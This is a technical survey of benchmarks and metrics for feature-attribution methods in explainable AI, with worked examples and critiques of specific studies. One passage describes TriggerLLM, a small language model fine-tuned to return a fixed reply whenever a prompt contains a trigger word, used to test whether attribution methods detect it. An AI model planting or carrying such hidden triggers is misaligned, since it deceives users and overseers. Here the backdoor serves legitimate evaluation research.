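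The trained OR networks had a prediction error of only 0.002, yet DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients went from perfect scores to errors of over 0.03. A plausible cause is the input in which every feature is false. It makes up about one row in a thousand, so a network that wrongly returned 1 for it would have a prediction error of only about 0.004. But every attribution for a true output uses that row as its reference input. If the network returns 1 for both inputs, there is no difference in output to divide among the features, and a correct method loses points.

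Handcrafted suites can still contain mistakes in their reference answers. Another unit test is meant to reward methods that give a non-zero score to a feature whose value of zero is informative, such as a heart rate of zero. But the printed reference answer for each feature is the change in output when zero replaces its value, which is always 0 for a feature that is already zero. Anyone who reuses the test should choose another reference value, such as 1. The unit tests are still useful for finding software faults, and one of them exposed the discrepancy in a popular library's version of DeepLIFT.

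### When training replaces handcrafting

XAI-Units has no handcrafted networks for images or text, so the original fault can return. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and the mask covers the shape plus a border of 3 pixels. In the balanced version every shape appears equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced version the background helps to predict the shape. Three methods gave these shares of attribution inside the mask:

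| Method | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, imbalanced | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

When the backgrounds became informative, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 86% to 93%, which suggests that it had begun to use them. The methods had not become worse, and a share of about 0.5 may be close to the right answer. A leaderboard that rewarded high shares would penalise methods for correctly attributing predictions to the background. Lee and colleagues infer the network's reliance on the background partly from the attributions themselves, which is circular. They could have confirmed it by putting each shape on a different background and counting how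 many predictions changed. The same check would show whether the transformer's 0.7 on balanced images reflects how the network behaves, as they suggest, or a weakness of the methods.

For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to give a fixed one-character reply whenever a prompt contained "Bumfuzzle" and to answer normally otherwise. They called the result TriggerLLM. They also trained another version harder to respond reliably, which greatly reduced its other abilities. It solved 8.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.8% for the first version and 49.8% for the original model.

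The score is roughly the trigger word's share of all positive attribution:

| Method | TriggerLLM | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation deletes one word at a time and records how the output changes. We would expect its perfect score if only the trigger affects the reply. The methods rank in the same order on both models, but the scores differ so much that a suite with only the milder version would make every method look useless.

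However, a method can identify the trigger and still give it a low share. In a prompt of 119 words, a trigger that scored ten times as high as each other word would get a share of 10/128, or 0.078. A model can also obey the trigger while still being influenced by the rest of the prompt. Both versions seem to have responded correctly to every trigger in a separate test, so that kind of accuracy could not have predicted the gap. The more reliable version provides a clearer reference answer, but it has lost most of its mathematical ability, so it is a poor stand-in for the language models people use.

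### Measuring what the trained model does

The remaining approach accepts whatever the model has learned and calculates the reference answer from its behaviour. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in 2023 with the artificial birds of FunnyBirds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe six removable parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body) and 50 classes, each with its own combination of part shapes and colours. The score of part $j$ is

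$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j),$$

where removing a part reveals the background behind it. If removing the wings lowers the class probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the wings get 0.6.

Removing a part usually creates an image unlike any the network has seen, so the change in output may be partly due to the image being unusual. FunnyBirds avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. The formula also handles substitutes correctly. In the example with four features, removing $C$ or $D$ changes the output but removing $A$ or $B$ does not, so the formula credits $C$ and $D$.

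Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data in 2026. For binary images, they turned the birds into silhouettes and dropped three classes that differed only in colour. For time series, they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from a central point, which gave up to 1,251 steps. For tables, they used the three features on a grid described earlier and lowered one feature by one step. The models' F1 scores were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. The main advantage over SynthGauss is that the reference answers describe the model whether it is right or wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore argue that the differences in model quality do not affect these answers.

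Removing a wing has a less localized effect on the time series than on the images. It shortens the outline, which shifts the later steps, so the change extends beyond the stretch of the series that represents the wing.

The comparison covered nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately, but only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds of data. The main score takes the smaller of the method's score and the reference score for each component and adds these up, so two identical distributions get 1.

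| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The silhouette results hardly separate the methods, with averages from 0.293 to 0.380 and standard deviations above 0.4 for the three leading methods. A second metric, which measures how well methods rank relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, reverses the order. LIME comes first with 0.932, and the three gradient-based methods score between 0.500 and 0.555, where 0.5 is chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the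 bird from the background even if the methods then assign importance to the wrong parts of the bird. For time series, they treated each time step as a separate feature and compared the series with only a few averaged examples, so KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 is weak evidence about the method in general.

### Two parts that can replace each other

The removal formula has trouble with parts that do the same job. Suppose a network recognises a class if the bird has either a certain beak or a certain tail, and this bird has both. Removing the beak changes nothing because the tail is still there, and removing the tail changes nothing because of the beak. Both get 0, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if both were missing. When the network requires both parts, the formula gives each of them the full credit:

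| Rule | Removal score, beak | Removal score, tail | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak or tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Beak and tail | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½, ½ |

The formula measures only what a part contributes when it is added last, not its average contribution over every order. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to metrics that remove features one by one, since the first feature removed from an OR always looks useless.

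This is probably not rare in FunnyBirds. Training on birds with missing parts makes removal safe, but it also teaches the network to recognise a class from the parts that remain, which encourages it to treat parts as substitutes for one another. A builder can address this by calculating exact Shapley values for each image. This takes little computation, because six parts have only 64 subsets to run the network on. The three features in the table would need only eight.

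The formula could also favour methods that work by removal. Feature ablation performs the same calculation, so if it removed the same parts in the same way, it would get a perfect score by definition, even for giving two zeros in the beak-or-tail case. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not include feature ablation. RISE and LIME, which hide random combinations of regions, came first and second on time series but did not lead on silhouettes by the main score, so the evidence for a general advantage is mixed.

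The bias is much clearer in the tables, where it favours gradients. The reference scores there are essentially slopes, so the Gradient method's score of 0.980 was almost guaranteed. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP compared each input with zeros, which measures something different. A method has an advantage whenever its calculation resembles the one used to produce the reference scores, whether or not either calculation involves removing anything.

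Feature ablation's perfect score on the more reliable trigger model is better evidence, because the reference answer there comes from how the model was trained, not from removing features. But feature ablation would fail there too if a prompt contained the trigger word twice, since deleting either copy would leave the other.

### Tests to run on a model before scoring any method

No single approach rules out every fault, but builders can test a model directly before they use it. These tests require only its outputs:

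1. **Compare its accuracy with what it could achieve without the planted feature.** Relabelling sets this limit in advance. Otherwise, train a second model on data from which the feature is missing. If the first model does not clearly beat the limit by the binomial formula, there is no evidence that it uses the feature.

2. **Keep the reference region and change everything else.** Fill the other features with values from other rows, or put the object on other backgrounds. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, state the ideal condition as $v(G) = v(N)$, meaning that the region $G$ alone gives the same output as the full input $N$. The model that uses $C$ and $D$ fails this test, as does one that needs a suppressor variable outside the region.

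3. **Remove the whole region and keep everything else.** The output should fall to the level the model gives when it has no information. If a mask covers only the beak and the model also accepts the tail, the beak passes the previous test but fails this one.

4. **Remove the parts in pairs.** If removing two parts together changes the output far more than the two separate removals added up, they can replace each other, and scores from single removals will be too low. With up to about ten parts, run every combination and use Shapley values.

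5. **Check the model on the reference input.** An error there affects every attribution that uses it, even if it barely affects average accuracy. Also check that the altered inputs resemble something in the training data.

6. **Repeat the tests for every model and every random seed.** Release the weights of the models that pass, together with their test results. For a model that fails, either measure a new reference answer from its outputs or leave it out of the comparison.

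## Choosing metrics and testing them

A bank's existing lending model has no planted feature, and nobody set its weights by hand, so there is no reference answer for its attributions. Metrics for such models rely on indirect evidence, such as how far the output falls when the top-scored features are missing. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, list the six groups of metrics in Quantus, the evaluation toolkit:

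- **Faithfulness** metrics test whether the scores match how the model responds to changes in the input.
- **Robustness** metrics test whether the scores stay similar when the input changes slightly.
- **Localisation** metrics test whether the attribution falls inside a mask.
- **Randomisation** metrics test whether the scores change when the model's weights become random or the question concerns another class.
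- **Complexity** metrics measure how few features carry most of the attribution.
- **Axiomatic** metrics check mathematical properties, such as whether the scores add up to the difference between two outputs.

Localisation needs a mask, like the ones for planted features. The other groups don't, and among these the faithfulness metrics disagree the most.

### How the main metrics work

In the formulas below, $w_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in group $S$ replaced by their reference values.

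To calculate deletion, sort the $d$ features from highest to lowest score, replace them one at a time and add up the outputs. If $T_i$ contains the top $i$ features, then

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{\setminus T_i}).$$

A low total is good, because the output should fall quickly if the top features support the prediction. Insertion starts from an input containing only reference values and restores the features in the same order, so a high total is good.

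The prediction gap on important features, the noise-based metric from OpenXAI's results, needs no reference input. The gap is $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$, where $x'$ is the input $x$ with noise added to the top $k$ features, and a larger gap is better.

Faithfulness correlation tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It draws random groups of features and correlates each group's total score with the fall in output when that group is missing:

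$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} w_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

The faithfulness metric in XAI-Bench uses single features instead of groups. The published formula takes the absolute value of each change in output but keeps the signs of the scores, so it can penalise correct negative scores. If three independent features contribute 5, −4 and 1, the correct scores have a correlation of only 0.18 with the absolute changes. Anyone who reuses the formula should either keep the signs of both the changes and the scores or take the absolute values of both.

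Monotonicity, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts with no known features and adds them from highest to lowest score. If $\delta_i$ is the change in output from adding the $i$-th feature, the metric is the share of features that change the output more than the next one does:

$$\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d-1} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,|\delta_i| > |\delta_{i+1}|\,\bigr].$$

Their printed formula has the inequality the other way round, so check the code before using it.

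Infidelity treats the scores as a forecast. If each feature $i$ falls by a random amount $I_i$, the scores predict that the output will fall by $\sum_i I_i w_i$. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i w_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A low value is good. Several features change at once, so infidelity can register interactions that tests of single features miss.

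All these metrics run the model on altered inputs, which may look unlike anything in its training data. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is meant to avoid this problem. It removes the top $k$ features from every row of the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and plots the new model's accuracy against $k$. A steep fall in accuracy counts in favor of the attribution method. ROAR takes a lot of computation because it needs attributions for every training row and a new model for each combination of $k$ and attribution method.

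ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model under test. In the earlier example, a model relied on $C$ and $D$, which were near copies of $A$ and $B$. An attribution that correctly named $C$ and $D$ would score badly under ROAR, because the retrained model would use $A$ and $B$ instead and stay accurate. If different classes lose different features, the retrained model can also predict the label from which features were removed.

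Robustness metrics compare an input's scores with those of its neighbours. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores within a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|g(x', f) - g(x, f)\|.$$

The local Lipschitz estimate divides each change in the attributions by the distance between the two inputs before taking the maximum. Low values are supposed to be good, but a method that returns the same attributions for every input gets a perfect 0 on both metrics.

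### Each metric has its own correct answer

The earlier model $f = 4a + 2b + c$ has three correct attributions for the input $(1, 3, 5)$. The table gives the scores for all three, with the best value in each row in bold. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction gap alters only the top feature, the correlations use all three pairs of features, and max-sensitivity uses a radius of 1.

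| Metric | Slopes (4, 2, 1) | Relative to zero (4, 6, 5) | Relative to the mean (0, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, reference (0, 0, 0), lower is better | 16 | **13** | 14 |
| Deletion, reference (1, 1, 0), lower is better | 32 | 23 | **22** |
| Deletion, reference (0, 2, 4), lower is better | **28** | 33 | 34 |
| Faithfulness correlation, reference (0, 0, 0) | −0.65 | **1** | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness correlation, reference (1, 1, 0) | −0.99 | 0.76 | **1** |
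| Monotonicity, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Monotonicity, reference (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | **1** |
| Prediction gap | **3.19** | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Infidelity, lower is better | **0** | 32 | 36 |
| Max-sensitivity, lower is better | **0** | 4 | 4 |

With zeros as the reference, deleting features in the Gradient × Input order ($b$, $c$, $a$) takes the output from 15 to 9, 4 and 0. The SHAP order ($c$, $b$, $a$) takes it from 15 to 10, 4 and 0. The score is the sum of the outputs after each deletion, and lower is better, so Gradient × Input beats SHAP by 13 to 14. With the means as the reference, the outputs are 11, 6 and 6 for Gradient × Input and 10, 6 and 6 for SHAP, so SHAP wins by 22 to 23. With the reference $(0, 2, 4)$, which lowers every feature by 1, ranking the features by slope gives the best score.

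The model and the attributions are the same in these rows. Even a metric that uses no reference answer defines what counts as a correct attribution, and the reference input is part of that definition. If a loan applicant wants to know what sets them apart from the average applicant, the bank should use average values as the reference input in both the attribution method and the metric.

The prediction gap and infidelity don't require choosing a reference input, but they measure slopes. A list of three zeros, which carries no information, gets an infidelity of 21, better than both lists of contributions. Max-sensitivity also favours the slopes here, but contributions are supposed to change when the feature values do, so a max-sensitivity of 4 is not a fault.

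### Which reference input to use for images

A table has a natural average row, but an image has no obvious value for an absent pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the choice of value matters. The manuscript is dated June 2024 but became public in December 2025. It uses deletion and insertion to score 14,000 attributions for ResNet50, a standard image network, under 11 reference inputs, including black pixels, random noise, the average colour of the data set or of the image, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies.

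The deletion ranking of the attribution methods varied so much with the reference input that a researcher could choose an input to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking hardly changed, which might seem a good reason to prefer insertion. That stability would be surprising in the three-feature example, where the top-ranked method under insertion changes exactly when the top-ranked method under deletion does.

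To find the reason, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal activations. Insertion accumulated 80% of its score on images far outside the training data, while deletion accumulated 80% of its score on fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from the reference input alone, which is unusual for the network. Methods therefore score best when their top pixels make the image look normal again in the fewest steps, and which methods do so depends much less on the reference input.

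If that is right, insertion is steady because it mostly measures how the network handles strange images. The explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Insertion was also less steady on a vision transformer. In a test with 6,000 attributions and nine reference inputs, its ranking depended more on the reference input than it had with ResNet50.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a steadier metric. Picard and colleagues tried this on 12 methods with ten reference inputs and found the ranking as unstable as before. In the three-feature example, Gradient × Input beats SHAP by 19 to 17 on the subtracted score when the reference is zeros, but loses by the same margin when the reference is the means.

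A good reference input should remove information without making the image strange, but none of the existing ones did both. Those that removed more information produced stranger images. Some removed less than expected, since the network confidently assigned a class to images containing only the reference input. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator replaces deleted snow with more snow, so the evidence remains.

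Their remedy is to make a separate reference image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the data set. For the same degree of strangeness, this image removed more information than the other reference inputs did.

The new reference input seems a sensible option to add to a suite, but there isn't yet a reason to trust the rankings it produces. Picard and colleagues measure how much information it removes by how far the network's final outputs fall, and zero activations lower those outputs almost by construction. They don't show that using it leads to correct rankings of methods, which would require a model with known attributions. The reference image also differs between networks, which makes their deletion scores harder to compare.

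### A metric's usable range

Using data with known distributions removes the uncertainty about absent features, but metrics can still disagree. The table adds four metrics to Liu and colleagues' 2021 comparison with true Shapley values, using the same network and data. Higher is better in every row except infidelity.

| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
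| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 |
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 |
| Infidelity | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

BreakDown comes last on true Shapley values and first on monotonicity. Liu and colleagues suggest that it does well on monotonicity because it picks the features with the greatest effect on the output one after another. But in their simulation of a wine-quality data set, breakDown came last on monotonicity as well, with 0.493 against 0.529 for random scores, so it may not have a general advantage on this metric that needs explaining.

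Monotonicity barely separates any of the methods from random scores. With five features, there are only four comparisons per row, and about half of them should be correct for random scores. Even breakDown's lead over the random control is only about two standard deviations across the ten trials.

We can judge the other metrics the same way, by dividing the gap between the best method and the random control by the typical standard deviation of the two. This gives about 26 for the correlation with true Shapley values and 23 for faithfulness, but only 2.3 for infidelity and 1.6 for ROAR. Such a small usable range might be enough to detect a terrible method, but not to rank six methods.

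A metric that gives a wide range of scores isn't necessarily right, and odd results can be hidden when the range is narrow. L2X comes second on infidelity even though its scores are unrelated to the true Shapley values. It may have ranked well because its scores were small, like the three zeros in the earlier example. In the wine simulation, SHAPR had a correlation of 0.945 with the true Shapley values but scored 0.549 on ROAR, well below the 0.698 for random scores. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining may give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated.

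The usable range also differs from one input to the next. With zeros as the reference, the three-feature model can only produce deletion totals between 13 and 17. A total of 14 is therefore good, but nobody could tell that from the number alone. A random ranking would provide a comparison, though a single one may be lucky or unlucky. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) instead compare an attribution with its own reversed ranking:

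$$\text{QGE} = \text{score}(w) - \text{score}(w^{\text{reversed}}).$$

They call this the Quality Gap Estimate. If higher scores are better, a positive value means that the ranking is better than average and a negative value means that it is worse. In the example, where lower scores are better, SHAP's order scores 14 and its reverse scores 16, so SHAP's order is better by 2. Gradient × Input's order is better than its reverse by 4.

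They checked the idea on two small tables by scoring every possible ranking of the features. The table with ten features has 3,628,800 rankings for each row, and there the estimate kept 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original metric. Comparison with random rankings needed more than six samples to do as well, while the estimate needs only two calculations of the metric. The estimate reversed the other 15% of pairs, so the raw metric is still better for comparing two methods on the same input. The estimate also inherits any fault in the metric, including a badly chosen reference input.

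### Testing the metrics themselves

Meta-evaluation tests whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can do this directly for ordinary neural networks, because it would require knowing the correct attributions. Their software, MetaQuantus, instead tests whether a metric behaves consistently.

MetaQuantus alters either the input, by adding noise, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random numbers centred on 1. Each alteration can be minor or disruptive. A minor one leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a sound metric should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. A disruptive one changes the predicted class, so the metric's scores should get worse.

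This produces four numbers between 0 and 1. For minor alterations, they are the average p-value from a test of whether the metric's scores have shifted, and the share of methods that keep their rank. For disruptive alterations, they are one minus the average p-value, and the share of scores that get worse. The overall result is the average of the four. Here are the results for ten metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, averaged over both kinds of alteration:

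| Group | Metric | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping (a form of deletion) | 0.698 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 |
| Randomisation | Model parameter randomisation | 0.697 |
| Randomisation | Random logit | 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 |
| Complexity | Complexity (entropy) | 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.610 |
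| Localisation | Share of attribution inside the mask | 0.580 |
| Localisation | Pointing game | 0.537 |

Across all of Hedström and colleagues' data sets, the robustness and randomisation groups of metrics did best. Localisation metrics reacted too little to disruption. The researchers' explanation is that large masks can contain much of the attribution even when it is scattered at random. Faithfulness metrics, especially faithfulness correlation, ranked methods differently after minor noise.

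The usable range of the overall result is much narrower than 0 to 1. If minor noise has no systematic effect on a metric, its p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which limits the metric's overall result to about 0.88. As expected, 14 of the 20 published averages lie between 0.45 and 0.57. A metric that returned random numbers would get about 0.46 overall, because the ImageNet test ranks only three methods and each would keep its rank a third of the time by chance.

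Faithfulness correlation scored 0.480 on this test, which is hardly distinguishable from random numbers. Only 33% to 34% of methods kept their rank after minor noise. This is probably partly because the metric draws its groups of pixels at random, so two runs on the same attribution can give different results. Drawing more groups should help. In the three-feature example, where it was possible to use every pair, the metric worked perfectly.

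The disruptive test is harder to justify for faithfulness. If someone replaces the linear model's weights with random ones, Gradient × Input still describes the new model exactly, so its faithfulness correlation with a zero reference should stay at 1. MetaQuantus would count that as a failure to react. Pixel flipping adds up the outputs for the original class, and randomizing the weights usually lowers those outputs regardless of the attribution. This may explain some of pixel flipping's high result.

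Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. Pixel flipping, for example, scored highest in the table even though deletion rankings depend heavily on the reference input. MetaQuantus can help reject an erratic metric or find better settings for it, but a high score doesn't show that the metric is valid.

### Choosing a small set of metrics

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found more than 400 metrics in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 families, of which 25 apply to feature attributions. The most popular family, with 119 references, compares explanations with known or annotated answers. The family that removes features in order of their scores has 75 references. Half of the families have five or fewer. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

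Some metrics duplicate each other, so running as many as possible isn't a solution. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three controls that ignore the model, using 2,000 images from each of two data sets. Sparseness and complexity ranked the methods almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 1.00. Max-sensitivity and its average version had correlations from 0.88 to 1.00. A suite that counts both metrics in such a pair gives double weight to the property they share.

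No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every network and data set that Stassin and colleagues tried. The study ranked only 12 methods and corrected strictly for multiple tests, so it could have missed weaker agreement. Still, anyone who reports a single faithfulness metric should expect another to rank the methods differently.

The builders of a suite with known attributions can test a metric's validity in a way that MetaQuantus cannot, by running the metric on the reference answer before scoring any method. If the metric measures what the suite means by a correct attribution, that answer should get the best score, or very close to it. In the three-feature example, contributions relative to the mean get an infidelity of 36, which is worse than the score for a list of zeros, so infidelity is not a valid test of such contributions. This check takes one extra run per metric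 and also catches sign errors and inverted inequalities.

When a model's true attributions are unknown, the choice of faithfulness metric should depend on the question. Deletion and faithfulness correlation suit questions about how much each feature contributed to a prediction, provided their reference input matches the comparison the user has in mind. The prediction gap and infidelity suit questions about slopes, or how steeply the prediction changes with each feature. ROAR is better for finding which features in a data set are needed for prediction than for explaining one trained model. If the choice of reference input is debatable, as it is for images, evaluators should repeat the test with two or three clearly different ones, such as a blurred image, the average colour and Picard and colleagues' network-specific image. If the best method changes with the reference input, they should report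 that instead of naming one method as best.

One faithfulness metric of the right kind, run with several settings, and one robustness metric are enough for most comparisons. A complexity metric is worth adding if people will read the attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and consider faithfulness the most important property when in doubt. Computing time may limit the choice of robustness metric. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours to run the average version of max-sensitivity on a single method, with five jobs in parallel and only ten random neighbours per image.

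Every benchmark should also run its metrics on a few controls: random scores, a list of zeros, and the reversed ranking of each method. The zeros expose metrics that favour small scores. Any fixed list, such as the zeros, also exposes robustness metrics that favour methods which ignore the input. If the best method's lead over the random scores isn't clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, the ranking should exclude that metric.

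Stassin and colleagues also advise using faithfulness metrics only to compare methods that produce similar maps. Gradient methods highlight scattered single pixels, and they usually score better on these metrics than class activation maps, which highlight smooth regions. This may be because replacing scattered pixels disturbs a network more than replacing one patch of the same size, in which case a better score is little evidence of a more accurate map. Having every method score the same patches would make the comparison fairer but the maps less detailed.

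Benchmark designers should settle the metrics and their settings before seeing any results, and publish the formula, the reference input, the number of features replaced per step, the size of the noise and the number of random samples. A metric's name isn't enough to identify it, since Quantus alone has two different metrics called monotonicity. Developers of new methods need one metric they have not tuned against, because a method can improve its deletion score by exploiting the reference input without describing the model any better.

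## Running a comparison and ranking the methods

An evaluator can start scoring methods once the models have passed their tests and the metrics are settled. This order matters because anyone who changes the settings, models or inputs after seeing the scores can easily end up with a method that ranks first just by chance.

### The protocol

1. Fix the list of methods and tune them equally. Each method gets the same number of settings to try, on inputs that the final comparison does not use. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings of a new method and only one of each rival. Even if all the settings are equally good, chance variation with a standard deviation of 0.02 will put the best of the 20 about 0.037 ahead on average. The lead disappears when the developer scores the chosen setting on fresh inputs.

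2. Add a random control and run it through the same code as the methods. Without one, a method that barely beats noise can get a respectable-looking score, and nobody will notice.

3. Train several models of each type from different random seeds. A result from one model describes that model, and the fault shows when another group trains its own copy and finds a different winner.

4. Choose the inputs before computing any attributions, at random and identically for every method. If the order changes with a second random draw, the first sample was too small or someone picked it to suit a method. Also decide whether to include wrong predictions. Leaving them out is common, but the results then say nothing about a model's mistakes, which are often what people want explained.

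5. Compute the scores and store one for each input, method, model and metric. Look for missing values and ties before going further. Sorting software usually gives tied methods different ranks anyway, and the symptom is a ranking that follows the order in which someone typed the list.

6. Report the spread, across models as well as across inputs. For two methods, take the difference on each input and report how often each one wins. An average alone can hide a few extreme values.

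7. Only then rank the methods, and give two methods the same rank if the gap between them is within the spread.

The third step takes a lot of compute, but a large number of inputs can't replace it. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.06 on one network, averaged over 1,000 images. If the differences for single images have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.0095 and A's lead looks decisive. Four more networks then give average differences of 0.02, −0.05, 0.04 and −0.02. Over the five networks, A leads by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, which is no evidence that A is better. Using more images would only have made the estimate for the first network more precise.

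Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, nearly followed this step in a related task, attributing a model's uncertainty to its features. They trained a network on each of five splits of the data and reported 95% intervals. Their results also show why the spread matters. On a wine-quality data set, a robustness metric for which lower is better averaged 4.5 for SHAP and 510 for LIME with the same kind of uncertainty estimate. They traced the metric's high averages to a few extreme rows and concluded that the mean was the wrong summary for it.

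### M4: five metrics on images and text

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared attribution methods on nine image networks and five language models. The image networks were VGG16, MobileNet, three ResNets and four vision transformers, all tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The language models classified the sentiment of film reviews. The methods included LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. They also included Generic Attribution and two versions of Bidirectional Explanations (BT), which are methods for transformers.

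M4 has five metrics:

- MoRF ("most relevant first") is deletion, reported as the average fall in output, so higher is better.
- ABPC is the area between two deletion curves, one that starts with the least relevant features and one that starts with the most relevant.
- PScore is the cosine similarity between a method's map for one model and its average map over several models.
- Infidelity is the forecasting error described earlier, and lower is better.
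- SynScore measures how well the map picks out painted patches, on models trained so that a patch reverses the label.

For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Attribution | MoRF | ABPC | PScore | Infidelity | SynScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 3.015 | 0.072 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
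| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the controls do much worse than the real methods holds for ABPC and SynScore. On MoRF, however, Grad-CAM beats random scores by only 0.029, and the constant control makes the metric seem far better at separating real methods from controls than it is.

PScore has no control results, though controls matter more for it than for the other metrics. A method that ignored the model and produced the same map every time would score a perfect 1. Unless each map's mean is subtracted first, random maps with values between 0 and 1, generated separately for each of nine models, would score about 0.88, which is higher than any of the three methods scored.

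Li and colleagues combined five metrics into one score per method by standardising each metric within each model, reversing the sign of infidelity and adding the results. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM came first with 1.2, ahead of Integrated Gradients with −0.54 and SmoothGrad with −0.67. But the SynScores differ by only 0.002, and standardising gives that difference as much weight as the differences on any other metric. Without SynScore, the totals recalculated from the table are 0.5 for SmoothGrad, 0.0 for Grad-CAM and −0.5 for Integrated Gradients, so SmoothGrad moves from last place to first. A metric on which every method scores almost perfectly should not affect the ranking.

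No method was consistently best across the benchmark, even within one family of networks. BT led on all four vision transformers, mostly by a wide margin. On the language models, it led only on DistilBERT, while Integrated Gradients came first on BERT-base and RoBERTa, and LIME on BERT-large and ERNIE. SmoothGrad came last on all five language models. Li and colleagues suspect that the noise it adds to word representations is hard to tune. If so, its low rank partly reflects tuning. They also note that LIME's calculation resembles those of MoRF and ABPC, which may raise its score. Three of them had developed BT with other colleagues, so it would be useful to know how much tuning each method received.

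Li and colleagues also correlated the metrics with one another. They found moderate correlations among ABPC, PScore and infidelity, with absolute values between 0.44 and 0.59, and suggest that each could replace the others. This seems risky, because ABPC and infidelity ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders on ResNet-50. The correlations pool all the pairs of model and method, so two metrics can correlate because they rank the models similarly, even if they rank the methods differently.

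### LATEC: twenty metrics on three kinds of data

Klein and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 17 methods, 20 metrics and nine data sets, which included photographs, scans, 3D volumes and point clouds (sets of points in space). They used two convolutional networks and a transformer for each data set. Some methods do not run on every network, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and data set, or 7,560 when the metrics are included.

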